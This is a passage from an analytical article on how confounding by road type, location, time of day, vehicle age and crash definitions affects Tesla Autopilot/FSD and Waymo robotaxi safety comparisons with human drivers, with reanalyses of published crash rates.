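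Goodall took the share of freeway driving from a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) study that recorded 28 cars, 25 of them Teslas with Autopilot, over 323,384 miles. Roads with speed limits of 55 mph or more made up 93% of the Autopilot miles but only 30% of the miles driven with active safety features alone. He took crash rates by road type from a national study that recorded about 3,500 volunteers in their own cars between 2012 and 2014. After he reweighted these drivers to match the ages of US licence holders, the rate of fairly serious crashes was 386 per 100 million miles on freeways and 776 elsewhere, 2.01 times as high. Freeways made up 28% of the volunteers' driving.

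Goodall then recalculated both of Tesla's rates as if 28% of the miles had been on freeways. For the first quarter of 2021, Tesla's report implies 23.9 crashes per 100 million Autopilot miles. If f is Autopilot's rate on freeways and 2.01f is its rate elsewhere, then:

0.93f + 0.07 × 2.01f = 23.9, so f is about 22.3

Weighting the two rates by the national proportions gives about 38.6 crashes per 100 million miles for Autopilot. The same adjustment raises the rate without Autopilot only from 48.8 to 49.5, because that driving was already close to the national mix. Autopilot's advantage for the quarter falls from 51% to 22%.

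Goodall's last step adjusted for age. In a survey of 424 Tesla owners, fewer than 1% were under 25, compared with 12% of US licence holders, and drivers under 25 had by far the highest crash rate. If Tesla's drivers had the same ages as other Americans, their crash rates would be about 11% higher. Averaged over the 11 quarters, the results look like this:

| Crashes per 100 million miles | Autopilot | Active safety only | Autopilot's advantage |
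| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As Tesla reported | 27.6 | 48.7 | 43% |
| Adjusted for road type | 44.6 | 49.4 | 10% |
| Adjusted for road type and age | about 49 | about 55 | 10% |

Adjusting for age does not change Autopilot's advantage because Goodall had a single age distribution for all Tesla owners and applied it to the crash rates both with and without Autopilot. The adjustment matters when Tesla owners are compared with the general public, who are younger. If owners of different ages use Autopilot to different extents, age could also affect the comparison between driving with and without it, but Goodall could not determine this from the survey.

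In two of the 11 quarters, both in 2019, Tesla's published crash rate was lower with Autopilot than without it, but the adjusted rate was higher. By Goodall's estimates, those quarters are examples of Simpson's paradox.

The 10% is rough because the MIT cars drove mostly around Boston, and Goodall had to assume that the 2.01 ratio held for Teslas, both with and without Autopilot. Tesla has since published figures for manual driving in 2025 that give a ratio of about 3.5 and a freeway share of 46%. Putting those two numbers into Goodall's calculation turns Autopilot's 10% advantage into a disadvantage of about 15%. This combines data from different years, so it isn't a valid measure of Autopilot, but it shows that whether Autopilot looks better or worse than manual driving depends on inputs that nobody outside Tesla knew well at the time. The finding that most of the 43% could have come from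 the roads is more secure.

Goodall could not extend the series past March 2021 because Tesla's next report changed its categories. The category for driving "without Autopilot but with our active safety features" became driving without "Autopilot technology", a term that covered both Autosteer and active safety features. Goodall found it unclear how the old and new categories corresponded, and concluded that nobody could compare their rates without further guidance.

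### Tesla's own figures by road type

The *Article 39* dashboard removes much of this guesswork because it gives miles and collisions for four classes of road. The figures below cover major collisions in North America from January to October 2025. The manual column is for Teslas with active safety features.

| Road class | Share of miles, FSD | Share of miles, manual | Collisions per million miles, FSD | Collisions per million miles, manual | FSD lower by |
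| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highway | 63% | 46% | 0.118 | 0.213 | 45% |
| Arterial | 11% | 10% | 0.144 | 0.459 | 69% |
| Urban collector | 22% | 33% | 0.383 | 0.760 | 50% |
| Local access | 4% | 11% | 0.597 | 0.999 | 40% |

Across all roads, there were 0.200 collisions per million miles with FSD and 0.507 without, a reduction of 61%. If manual drivers had divided their miles among road types as FSD users did, their rate would have been 0.394 and the reduction 49%. In the notation above, the raw ratio of 0.39 is the ratio on matched roads, 0.51, multiplied by the confounding from road type, 0.78. FSD has the lower rate on every class of road, so matching roads does not reverse the comparison. The effect of road type is much smaller than it was for Autopilot because people now use FSD on all kinds of roads.

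Confounding by road type can also hide an improvement. FSD's overall rate of major collisions fell by 20% between 2024 and 2025. Over the same period, the highway share of its miles fell from 68% to 63%, so the later driving was on riskier roads. With the 2025 mix of roads in both years, the fall is 29%. (The rate on highways alone rose by 17%, but there were only 29 highway collisions in 2024, so that could easily be chance.)

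### Newer cars with more safety equipment

The average vehicle on North American roads is 12.6 years old, according to the dashboard. Most Teslas are much newer, and carmakers have added crash-avoidance features gradually, so comparing Teslas using FSD with the US average attributes to FSD benefits that any recent car may have. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, Koopman includes the average car's age among several objections and calls Tesla's release "marketing puffery".

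Tesla's own fleet gives an idea of how large this effect could be. Its oldest cars, mainly early Model S and Model X vehicles without active safety features, had 1.18 major collisions per million miles in 2025. Manually driven Teslas with those features had 0.507, which is 57% fewer, on nearly the same mix of roads. The equipment may not explain the whole difference, because drivers of ten-year-old Teslas may differ from drivers of new ones, and the rate for the old cars is based on only 189 collisions. Tesla treats these old cars as the closest match to the average vehicle on the road. Comparing FSD with them helps estimate what would happen if people traded in old cars for new Teslas with FSD, but it doesn't isolate what FSD adds to a new Tesla.

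### Choosing when to switch the system on

Comparing Teslas with other Teslas on the same class of road does not control for when drivers choose to use FSD. Tesla acknowledges this more openly in the dashboard than in its advertising. In the dashboard, Tesla lists traffic density, weather, time of day and the complexity of the situation as factors it cannot control for across the fleet, and says that "residual confounding within road classes cannot be fully excluded".

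The direction of this bias is uncertain. Drivers may prefer to drive themselves in heavy rain or on unfamiliar streets, which would make FSD look safer than it is. But some people probably switch it on because they are tired or have had a drink, which would make it look less safe than it is. FSD also requires a monthly subscription, and people who pay for it may drive differently from those who don't.

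Drivers also choose from moment to moment whether to use the system. Goodall notes that people often disengaged Autopilot to change lanes or to prepare to leave a freeway, when the risk of a crash is higher. Tesla attributes a crash to FSD if the system was active at any point in the five seconds before impact. This sensible rule prevents the company from blaming the driver for a crash that follows a last-second handover. But if a driver turns FSD off half a minute before a difficult merge and crashes while merging, the crash is not attributed to FSD.

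Suppose the hardest 1% of miles account for 20% of crash risk, and FSD users always drive those miles themselves. FSD would then drive 99% of the miles but face only 80% of the risk. Its crash rate would be 19% lower than that of people who drive whole trips manually, even if it drove exactly as they do.

### The person behind the wheel

FSD's crash rate, like that of any Level 2 system, reflects the system and its driver together. Whether the driver's contribution counts as confounding depends on the claim. The driver belongs in the rate if the claim is that a Tesla is safer with FSD on and an attentive driver watching, because that combination is what Tesla is selling. But if the claim is that the software drives better than people do, the driver is a confounder, because the FSD group has a human and a computer watching the road, while the manual group has a human with warnings and emergency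 braking.

The claim on Tesla's dashboard is about the driver and the software together. Tesla attributes the low collision rates partly to the driver's ability to take over and to the camera that checks whether the driver is paying attention. Elon Musk and other Tesla leaders have been less careful. They have cited statistics that they say prove FSD is up to 10 times safer than human drivers, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators* (2026). If they mean the software alone, no crash rate from supervised driving can support that claim.

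Tesla's case holds up fairly well for the combination of FSD and a supervising driver. If FSD had no effect, the miles people drove with it would have to have been about twice as safe as other miles on the same class of road, for reasons unrelated to FSD. That isn't impossible, since drivers under 25 in Goodall's data crashed almost three times as often as those aged 40 to 54. But weather, time of day, drivers and takeovers would together have to favour FSD strongly on all four classes of road. It seems more likely that supervised FSD reduces major collisions compared with manual driving in a similar Tesla, but by less than 49%.

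### What Tesla counts as a crash

Mismatched definitions also bias the comparisons, most of all the one with the US average. Tesla records a major collision when the car's airbags or another non-resettable restraint deploys. For the US average, it uses a federal sample of police-reported crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle needed towing. It divides the estimated number of vehicles involved in such crashes by the miles driven by all vehicles in the country.

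Tesla's reason for choosing this sample is that the alternatives were worse. One federal source covers only fatal crashes, and in another about 72% of crashes cause only property damage. But a car can need towing even though its airbags did not deploy, and when two cars collide and one needs towing, the US count goes up by two. A Tesla in the same collision would not count as having a major one unless its own restraints deployed. (Human drivers also fail to report many crashes, which works against Tesla here.)

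It is hard to say how much this matters. In the national driving study that Goodall used, airbags deployed about once every 3.7 million miles. FSD's 5.1 million miles per crash would be 1.4 times that figure, instead of seven times the benchmark. But the rate implies that the study recorded only about nine such crashes. Scanlon and colleagues' freeway data give higher rates, from one vehicle every 2.8 million miles in Phoenix to one every million in Atlanta, though they count every vehicle in a crash where any airbag deployed. Tesla's advantage over the average American car could therefore be far less than sevenfold, but these sources don't give a reliable replacement figure.

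Tesla estimated some of its other US averages using data from its own cars. The federal sources don't split crashes and miles into highway and non-highway in a way that matches Tesla's data, so Tesla took the ratio between the two from its own manually driven cars and applied it to the US total. It estimated the US rate of minor collisions in the same way. If the US average for major collisions is too high, these estimates are too high by the same proportion, so they cannot confirm the main result.

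Tesla's count also depends on cars reporting their own crashes. According to a letter to NHTSA that Senator Markey's office published, Tesla sometimes receives no data after a crash, reportedly including several fatal ones, which leaves "a self-selected dataset". Missing crashes would make Tesla look safer than it is compared with the US average, which comes from police reports. They would distort the comparison between FSD and manual driving only if crashes went missing more often under one than the other.

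### What European regulators saw

Tesla has used both its weaker and its stronger comparison to seek approval for FSD in Europe. The Dutch vehicle regulator, RDW, approved the system in April 2026. Soon afterwards, a Tesla policy manager claimed in slides sent to Swedish regulators that cars using FSD travel more than seven times as far between crashes as the average US driver, and that FSD could have saved 32,000 lives and prevented 1.9 million injuries.

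Reuters obtained the slides through public records requests. It had already asked independent traffic-safety researchers to examine Tesla's method, and ten of the eleven concluded that the material was misleading marketing and not a safety analysis, according to New Mobility News' *Reuters* (2026). They objected to the differences in crash severity and vehicle age, and to the estimate of lives saved. That estimate assumes that an FSD-equipped Tesla would replace every vehicle in the country, including freight trucks and motorcycles. US roads had about 39,000 deaths in 2024, and the estimate implies preventing roughly four in five of them. The estimate also applies a ratio for airbag crashes to deaths. Scanlon and colleagues warn against assuming that good results in milder crashes also apply to fatal ones, which tend to happen in different ways.

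It isn't clear that the slides changed any decision. RDW told Reuters that it does its own tests rather than relying on marketing claims, and that it had audited the data Tesla collected during testing. The Swedish agency said it looks "beyond headline figures". But a Greek regulator, explaining why Greece aimed to approve FSD, cited data from across the Atlantic showing a large drop in accidents. The ministry would not say whether the data were Tesla's.

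Tesla North (2026) reported that in FSD's first eight weeks in the Netherlands, cars using it had no collisions in 16.6 million highway kilometres and three in 7 million kilometres on other roads. Manually driven Teslas had 33 in 158.7 million highway kilometres and 109 in 152.9 million on other roads. Tesla summarised this as 3.5 times fewer collisions with FSD, but 70% of the FSD distance was on highways, compared with about half of the manual distance. At the manual rates for each road type, the FSD driving would have produced about 8.4 collisions. The actual three are 2.8 times fewer, and a fourth would have reduced that ratio to 2.1.

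By September the comparison covered five countries and more than 100 million kilometres, with 12 collisions on FSD and 627 in manual driving, according to Reuters' *Tesla touts European supervised self-driving safety data ahead of EU vote*. Tesla put the improvement at 4.1 times. EVWire points out that the figure had been 5.2 times in July.

In August, Reuters' *Pressured by Tesla, European regulators keep 'Full Self-Driving' safety data secret* reported that RDW and other regulators had declined to publish the safety data behind the approval, calling the data commercially sensitive. On 1 September Tesla released its dashboard, which it said regulators had received in April. Outsiders can now repeat the adjustment for road type, but they cannot adjust for weather, time of day or driver age. Dudley Curtis of the European Transport Safety Council, a watchdog group, had suggested in June that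 Tesla "give the data to a university" and have a qualified researcher check it.

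## Matching the human benchmark to the streets robotaxis drive

Waymo's comparison with human drivers avoids some of the problems with Tesla's. No owner decides when to switch the system on, and Waymo knows where its vehicles drove every mile. Human drivers leave no such record, so it is hard to estimate how often they would have crashed on the same streets at the same times.

### Starting with a county

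Waymo's researchers begin with police records from the counties where the robotaxis operate, such as Maricopa County, which includes Phoenix. They keep only passenger vehicles that crashed on surface streets, because Waymo's fleet has no trucks and its published comparison leaves out freeways. They then divide the number of these vehicles by the miles that passenger vehicles drove on surface streets in the same county, using official traffic estimates.

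The benchmark counts crashed vehicles, not crashes. A collision between two cars therefore counts twice, and Waymo's own rate likewise counts each Waymo that crashes. In 2022, about 5.9 million police-reported crashes in the US involved 10.5 million vehicles. Waymo calculates that this is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. Comparing a robotaxi fleet with the crashes-per-mile figure would make its crash rate relative to human drivers look almost 80% too high.

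A county benchmark is already much better than a national one. The fatal crash rate on surface streets is 8.4 times as high in Memphis as in Boston, according to Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026), a summary of two studies by the company's researchers. The US average is about three times Boston's rate and a third of Memphis's.

Even a county average mixes safer and riskier areas, and robotaxis divide their miles among those areas differently than people do. Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024) found in *Dynamic Benchmarks* that Waymo's miles were more concentrated in commercial districts and on routes between dense areas, while people did more of their driving in residential areas.

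### Reweighting by location

Chen and colleagues corrected for this difference using 21.9 million rider-only miles that Waymo had driven in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Maricopa counties by June 2024. Their method works like this:

1. Lay a grid over the county, with cells that average about 1.27 square kilometres.
2. Place each human crash from 2022 in its cell, using the coordinates in the police record or, if those are missing, the street names.
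3. Estimate how far people drove in each cell. A stretch of road contributes its length times its average daily traffic, and a road that crosses several cells contributes to each in proportion to the length inside it. Then scale the results to match the county's total for passenger vehicles on surface streets.
4. Divide crashes by miles to get a human crash rate for each cell.
5. Average these rates, weighting each cell by the miles that Waymo drove in it.

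The last step is the formula:

adjusted benchmark = sum over all cells of (Waymo's miles in the cell × human crash rate in the cell) ÷ Waymo's total miles

This is the same reweighting that gave the 43% in the example of easy and hard roads, with map cells in place of the two kinds of road. Here is an invented county with only three cells:

| | Human miles (millions) | Human crashes | Human crashes per million miles | Share of robotaxi miles |
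| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Residential | 60 | 120 | 2 | 40% |
| Shopping district | 30 | 120 | 4 | 35% |
| Downtown | 10 | 80 | 8 | 25% |
| Whole county | 100 | 320 | 3.2 | 100% |

The county benchmark is 3.2 crashes per million miles. Weighted by the robotaxis' miles, it is 0.40 × 2 + 0.35 × 4 + 0.25 × 8 = 4.2, or 1.31 times the county figure. If the robotaxis have 2.1 crashes per million miles, that is 34% fewer than the county benchmark but 50% fewer than people would have had on the same streets.

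Suppose a more cautious company also has 2.1 crashes per million miles, but does 80% of its driving in the residential cell, 15% in the shopping district and 5% downtown. Its adjusted benchmark is 2.6. The county comparison still shows 34% fewer crashes, but the company has just 19% fewer than people would have had on its streets.

### The effect in three counties

The table gives Chen and colleagues' adjusted benchmark divided by the county benchmark. A ratio above 1 means Waymo drove more in places where people crash often.

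| Type of crash | San Francisco | Maricopa | Los Angeles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Police-reported | 1.38 | 1.14 | 1.21 |
| Any injury | 1.38 | 1.19 | 1.34 |
| Airbag deployment | 1.32 | 1.12 | 1.24 |
| Serious injury or death | 1.47 | 1.20 | 0.99 |
| Death | 1.10 | 1.16 | 0.93 |

The adjustment raised the human crash rate in San Francisco by 10 to 47%, depending on the severity of the crash. The benchmark for police-reported crashes there went from 5.86 to 8.08 per million miles. The rate rose by 12 to 20% in Maricopa County, and in Los Angeles the change ranged from a 7% decrease to a 34% increase. The changes for fatal crashes are the least reliable because those crashes are rare, and both decreases in Los Angeles are small enough to be chance.

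Waymo's choice of where to operate would have made a county benchmark understate its advantage in 13 of the 15 comparisons, because many of its customers were in places where people crash often.

Waymo drove most of its first 100,000 rider-only miles in San Francisco in the Sunset, a southwestern neighbourhood with lower crash rates than the areas it added later. The ratio for the city was below 1 then, so a city-wide benchmark would have made Waymo look safer than it was. The ratio rose above 1 as the service expanded, most recently into the northeast.

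In Arizona, Waymo's first fleet, of Chrysler Pacifica minivans, drove all of its 909,000 miles in Chandler and had a ratio of 1.01 for police-reported crashes. The Jaguars that replaced it also served downtown Phoenix and Scottsdale, and their ratio was 1.14. If an analyst had used the same unadjusted benchmark for both fleets, Waymo would have seemed to become less safe relative to human drivers as it moved into riskier areas, even if its relative safety had not changed.

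### Driving late at night

Chen and colleagues also adjusted for time of day, but only in San Francisco, where the county transportation authority had estimated traffic by time of day for 2016. Waymo did 40.5% of its driving between 6:30 p.m. and 3 a.m., while people did 24.1% of theirs, and the rate of police-reported crashes in those hours was 25% above average. Waymo did a smaller share of its driving than people did during the morning commute, when the crash rate was 34% below average.

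Reweighting by time of day alone raised the human crash rate by 5 to 16% for most types of crash. It lowered the rate of fatal crashes by 2%, with a wide margin of error. These estimates are rough because the traffic data were eight years old and did not separate surface streets from freeways, or passenger vehicles from trucks.

Waymo's researchers have since used better data to adjust human crash rates for place and time together. *Do time of day and day of week matter*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, uses detailed traffic volumes from the company Inrix for the counties that contain Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Between midnight and 4 a.m., human crash rates were 2.0 to 4.8 times the overall average on weekdays and 2.7 to 6.2 times on weekends. People do only 1.5% of their driving in those hours, but overnight driving is four times as large a share of Waymo's driving.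 If people drove where and when Waymo does, their crash rates would be 1.41 to 1.71 times as high as they are now.

Over 127 million miles, Waymo had 82% fewer injury crashes than this matched benchmark, 86% fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed and 90% fewer with a serious or fatal injury. The company estimates that it avoided 359 injury crashes, 189 of them between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m. Without the adjustment for place and time, the 82% would fall to between 69% and 75%, but Waymo would still have far fewer injury crashes than the benchmark.

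### Waymo's results through June 2026

Waymo's most recent release covers driving through June 2026 (Carscoops, *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes*, 2026). It adjusts the human benchmark for location but not for time of day. Because the robotaxis drive more at night, this probably makes Waymo's advantage over the average driver look slightly smaller than it is.

| Area | Rider-only miles (millions) | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Fewer injury crashes | Fewer serious-injury crashes |
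| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% | 90% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% | 94% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% | 100% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% | 100% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% | 100% |
| All areas | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 95% |

Human crash rates vary much more between cities than Waymo's do. The reduction is largest in the Bay Area mainly because the human benchmark there is so high. The Bay Area accounts for 30% of Waymo's miles but about 59% of the 841 injury crashes Waymo estimates it avoided. Without the Bay Area, the overall reduction would be about 73% instead of 82%. Waymo could therefore raise or lower this figure just by moving cars between cities.

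The ranking of the cities depends on which crashes the analyst counts. The insurance institute's study, which included milder crashes, found a smaller reduction in San Francisco than in Phoenix or Los Angeles.

The reductions of 100% come from small numbers. Over the distance Waymo drove in Atlanta, human drivers would have had about two serious-injury crashes. A fleet no safer than human drivers could easily have had none. In Los Angeles the expected number is about ten, so Waymo's record of none there is much stronger evidence.

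Location matching changes the percentage less when the advantage is this large. If the ratio for injury crashes in San Francisco is still 1.38, matching raises Waymo's reduction there from 86% against an unadjusted benchmark to 90%. The same adjustment would raise a 20% reduction to 42%, so it matters most for a system whose crash rate is close to that of human drivers.

Waymo doesn't yet report deaths separately because it hasn't driven far enough to show a difference from human drivers. It relies partly on simulations instead. In its researchers' reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, the system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond.

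### Which kinds of crash Waymo avoids

In 2025 Waymo's researchers published a study of 56.7 million rider-only miles that divided crashes into 11 types. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), collisions between vehicles at intersections fell the most, and injury crashes involving only one vehicle also fell significantly.

Waymo's current data, which cover almost five times as many miles, show the same pattern. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected for human drivers, a reduction of 96%. It had 2 single-vehicle injury crashes instead of 72, and 7 crashes that injured pedestrians instead of 93. Rear-end injury crashes fell much less, from an expected 169 to 88. They made up about half of Waymo's injury crashes but a sixth of the human benchmark.

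Jang's analysis helps explain the difference. It covers every company that reports automated-vehicle crashes to NHTSA, not only Waymo, and compares the mix of crash types with police-reported human crashes from 2021 to 2024. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless vehicles were struck about eight times as often as they struck another vehicle. Among human drivers the two are equally common, since every rear-end crash has one striking vehicle and one struck vehicle. Even a very good driver would therefore find it hard to avoid most of the driverless vehicles' rear-end crashes.

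Abrupt braking could also produce this pattern, because a car that stops unexpectedly gets hit from behind more often. Jang looked for signs of this and found none. Driverless vehicles had already stopped in 52% of their rear-end crashes, compared with 65% for human-driven vehicles.

Jang compared the mix of crashes, which requires no mileage, so the results do not depend on Waymo's count of its own miles. Single-vehicle crashes made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones, at 0.19 to 0.56 times the human share, which fits Waymo's figures. Crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path also made up a smaller share, at 0.23 to 0.46 times the human share. That result is less certain, because a language model classified the crashes from descriptions written by the companies. Neither result shows that driverless vehicles crash less often overall, since a fleet could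 have the same mix of crashes at any crash rate.

### Insurance claims and newer cars

Insurance claims provide a comparison that does not rely on police reports. Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, worked with Waymo to compare claims against the robotaxis with claims against human drivers. The data on human drivers came from more than 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles of driving.

In December 2024, Waymo announced results for 25.3 million miles (Waymo, 2024, quoted in Human Progress). There were nine property damage claims, compared with 78 expected for human drivers, and two bodily injury claims, compared with 26. These are reductions of 88% and 92%. Both injury claims were still open, so Waymo might not have had to pay either.

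The study also compared Waymo with newer cars, from model years 2018 to 2021. Against these, property claims were 86% lower and injury claims 90% lower. Working backwards from the percentages, people in newer cars would have had roughly 64 property claims and 20 injury claims over the same distance. That is about a fifth fewer than the average driver, and still far more than Waymo. The age of the cars on the road can therefore explain only a small part of Waymo's advantage. (As with Tesla's older and newer cars, the drivers may differ too.)

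A liability claim is a demand that someone pay for damage to another person, so this comparison mostly leaves out crashes in which another driver hit a robotaxi. It comes closer than a crash count to measuring how often the system causes harm, but it doesn't measure fault directly, because people can make unfounded claims or not claim at all.

An earlier Swiss Re study, of 3.8 million miles, built its benchmark from the claim rates of drivers living in each zip code, weighted by how far Waymo drove there. This is less precise than using map cells, because people often crash a long way from home. Chen and colleagues point out that the study also didn't adjust for road type. Including freeways probably made the benchmark a little too low for Waymo's driving, which would have made Waymo look worse by comparison.

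### What the benchmark still leaves out

The location adjustment treats every mile within a cell as equally risky, although one cell can contain both a busy main road and a cul-de-sac. Chen and colleagues could not use much smaller cells, because crash locations in police records are imprecise and the traffic data lack detail for local roads. They expect large cells to make the adjusted benchmark too close to the unadjusted one. But if robotaxis drive on safer streets than people do within a cell, the adjusted benchmark will be too high, and Waymo will look better than it should.

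The human benchmark is also not adjusted for weather. Chen and colleagues found no data on how far people drive in the heavy rain, heavy fog and blowing sand that Waymo's vehicles avoid, but they note that such weather is fairly rare in the areas they studied. Neither the Waymo data nor the human benchmark includes driving in snow.

Unlike human-driven cars, robotaxis also often travel with nobody inside. Nearly half of Waymo's miles in California are empty, according to Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. An empty robotaxi can injure only people outside it. In Jang's comparison of driverless and human crashes, someone was injured in 14% of driverless crashes with an empty vehicle, 44% of those with a passenger, and 66% of human crashes. Jang estimates that empty vehicles account for about 42% of the difference between driverless and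 human crashes in how often someone is injured.

Waymo says its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car. It reports 82% fewer crashes in which any vehicle's airbags deployed, the same as its reduction in injury crashes. This is good evidence against the idea that empty seats explain most of its advantage.

Empty miles also matter to someone deciding whether to take a robotaxi or drive, because a robotaxi has to reach its passenger first, while a private car rarely travels without a person in it. If half of all Waymo's miles were empty, each mile with a passenger would require two miles of driving. Waymo would then have about 1.3 injury crashes per million passenger-carrying miles, which is 64% below the human benchmark instead of 82% below.

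Waymo considers the related worry that cheap robotaxis could increase the total amount of driving, and argues that total driving would have to grow by more than 80% to cancel out its safety benefit. This understates its case. At an injury-crash rate 82% below the human one, robotaxis would have to drive more than five times as far as the cars they replaced to cause as many injury crashes.

### Which human driver is the right comparison

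Waymo's benchmark of all local drivers, drunk or sober, is the right comparison if robotaxis replace a typical cross-section of human driving.

Robotaxi trips may not replace average human driving, particularly late at night. Suppose two people leave a bar at 2 a.m. and each takes a Waymo. One would otherwise have driven home drunk, and the other would have called an Uber. The robotaxi probably prevents much more risk on the first trip than on the second. The benchmark matched by time of day gives both trips the average human crash rate for that hour, which drunk drivers raise. More than half of the injury crashes that Waymo estimates it avoided were in the evening and overnight, so it matters how these passengers would otherwise have travelled, but none of the crash data include this.

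An attentive, sober driver is a more demanding comparison. Waymo tests how well its system avoids collisions against a model of such a driver, which it calls "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict". However, it lacks the mileage data to calculate a crash rate for these drivers on real roads. Regulators and courts may still prefer this standard, since few people would accept a robotaxi that drove only a little better than a population that includes drunk drivers.

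Professional drivers are arguably the closest match, because they do the same job in the same places. Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, tried this comparison using 5.6 million miles of human ride-hail driving in San Francisco. Two university institutes had studied some of the same vehicles, and combining their estimates required assumptions about why the results differed. The combined estimate was one crash every 15,414 miles. In *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, Chen and Shladover (2024) argue that the choices behind this benchmark made human ride-hail drivers look worse than they were. (This is a different Chen from the Waymo researcher.) Waymo says that no public source gives crashes and mileage for taxi or ride-hail drivers across the range of outcomes Waymo reports.

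Even without those data, we can calculate that a group of human drivers would need 82% fewer injury crashes than the average driver in the same places to match Waymo. If sober, attentive drivers had half the average rate, Waymo would still have 64% fewer injury crashes than they do. No large group of human drivers seems likely to match Waymo, because careful drivers also get hit by other people. But Waymo's advantage over a good professional driver could be much smaller than 82%.

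### Who did the research, and the RAVE checklist

Waymo employees did most of this work. *Dynamic Benchmarks* has five authors, all of whom worked for the company, and Swiss Re collaborated with Waymo on its studies. Only Jang's study and the insurance institute's were independent. Waymo's main crash-rate studies have passed peer review, and the company publishes the human crashes, human miles and Waymo miles for each map cell, so outsiders can repeat the location adjustment or try a different one.

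The RAVE (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation) checklist is an attempt to set common rules for such studies. Its recommendations include matching the two groups' crash definitions and driving conditions as closely as possible, accounting for other factors that could bias the result, and choosing cautious estimates where data are uncertain. An international standard based on the checklist is in preparation.

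The checklist's lead author, Scanlon, works for Waymo and also helped develop the human benchmarks. The second author, Teoh, works for the insurance institute. Waymo has published an assessment of its 56.7-million-mile study against the checklist. This makes the study's choices easier to inspect, but Waymo was assessing its own work by rules its employees helped write. The insurance institute's separate estimate is stronger support for the claim that Waymo's vehicles are safer than the average human driver where they operate.

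## Which crashes are counted on each side

A robotaxi company has had to report scraped bumpers that most drivers would ignore, so a raw count of its crashes includes many that are missing from the human figures. Waymo's researchers add an estimate of unreported crashes to the human figures, while the insurance institute's researchers removed the robotaxi crashes that an ordinary driver would not have reported.

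### How the insurance institute chose its crashes

Teoh and colleagues began with the 977 separate incidents in federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024. They dropped 239 that happened off public roads, happened while a person was driving, or were not really crashes, such as a parking gate arm coming down on a car. They also dropped two with descriptions too incomplete to use, which left 736 incidents involving Waymo, Cruise, Zoox and other companies.

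The three researchers read the companies' descriptions and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. They answered yes for 80 crashes, maybe for 79 and no for 577. The 159 yes and maybe crashes make up 22% of the total, and 64 of them involved Waymo vehicles with no human driver. Those vehicles drove about 50 million miles, so they had 1.28 such crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower.

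The result depends heavily on the cutoff. Waymo's driverless vehicles had 372 of the 736 incidents. Counting all 372 would give 7.4 per million miles, 83% above the human rate, while counting only the 25 that the researchers were sure about would give 0.5, 88% below it. Using all 372 would clearly be unfair, because the human rate leaves out most minor crashes. The choice between 25 and 64 is less obvious, and the researchers used 64 to be cautious.

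They also checked their judgements against signs of police involvement in the federal data. The police were involved in 68% of the "yes" crashes, 42% of the "maybe" crashes and 16% of the "no" crashes. Teoh and colleagues take this to mean that they probably counted too many robotaxi crashes. But 16% of 577 is about 92 crashes that they left out. In total, the police were involved in about 180 of the 736 crashes, slightly more than the 159 that the researchers kept. The check therefore supports their count as roughly right, but not as especially cautious. (People may also be quicker to call the police about a robotaxi than about another driver, which would favour the lower number.)

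### Results by city

The last two columns in this table are calculated from the study's counts and rates.

| Area | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo's difference, all crashes | Waymo's difference, injury crashes | Human crashes with no recorded injury |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower | 81% lower | 71% |
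| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower | 75% lower | 47% |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower | 78% lower | 56% |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher | no injury crashes | 59% |
| All areas | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower | 81% lower | 63% |

The paper puts Austin at 3% higher, and IIHS's own summary, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), puts it at 4%. The difference is due to rounding, and neither figure means much because both are based on two crashes.

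The overall human rate of 4.06 crashes per million miles depends on where people drove, and Waymo's miles were distributed differently. Weighting the four human rates by Waymo's miles gives 3.84, or about 192 expected crashes. Waymo had 64, which is 67% fewer, almost the same reduction as before. Compared with people, Waymo did a larger share of its driving in both Phoenix, where the human rate is highest, and San Francisco, where it is lowest, so the two effects nearly cancel out. Matching the calendar years as well gives a 69% reduction.

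This adjustment corrects only for the mix of cities. It doesn't fix errors in an individual city's human crash rate, and San Francisco's rate looks doubtful.

### Two human injury rates for San Francisco

Teoh and colleagues put the human rate of injury crashes in San Francisco at 1.27 per million miles. Waymo puts it at 6.71, more than five times as high. Both figures count vehicles involved in crashes, exclude freeways and come from police reports. *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis*, an earlier study by Waymo's researchers (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2023), gives two intermediate figures that help explain the gap.

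| Human injury-crash rate | Vehicles per million miles | Increase from the row above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Urbanised area, police reports, 2022 to 2024 | 1.27 | |
| San Francisco County, passenger vehicles, police reports, 2022 | 3.98 | 3.1 times |
| The same, corrected for unreported crashes | 5.82 | 1.5 times |
| Waymo's current benchmark, also weighted by where its cars drive | 6.71 | 1.2 times |

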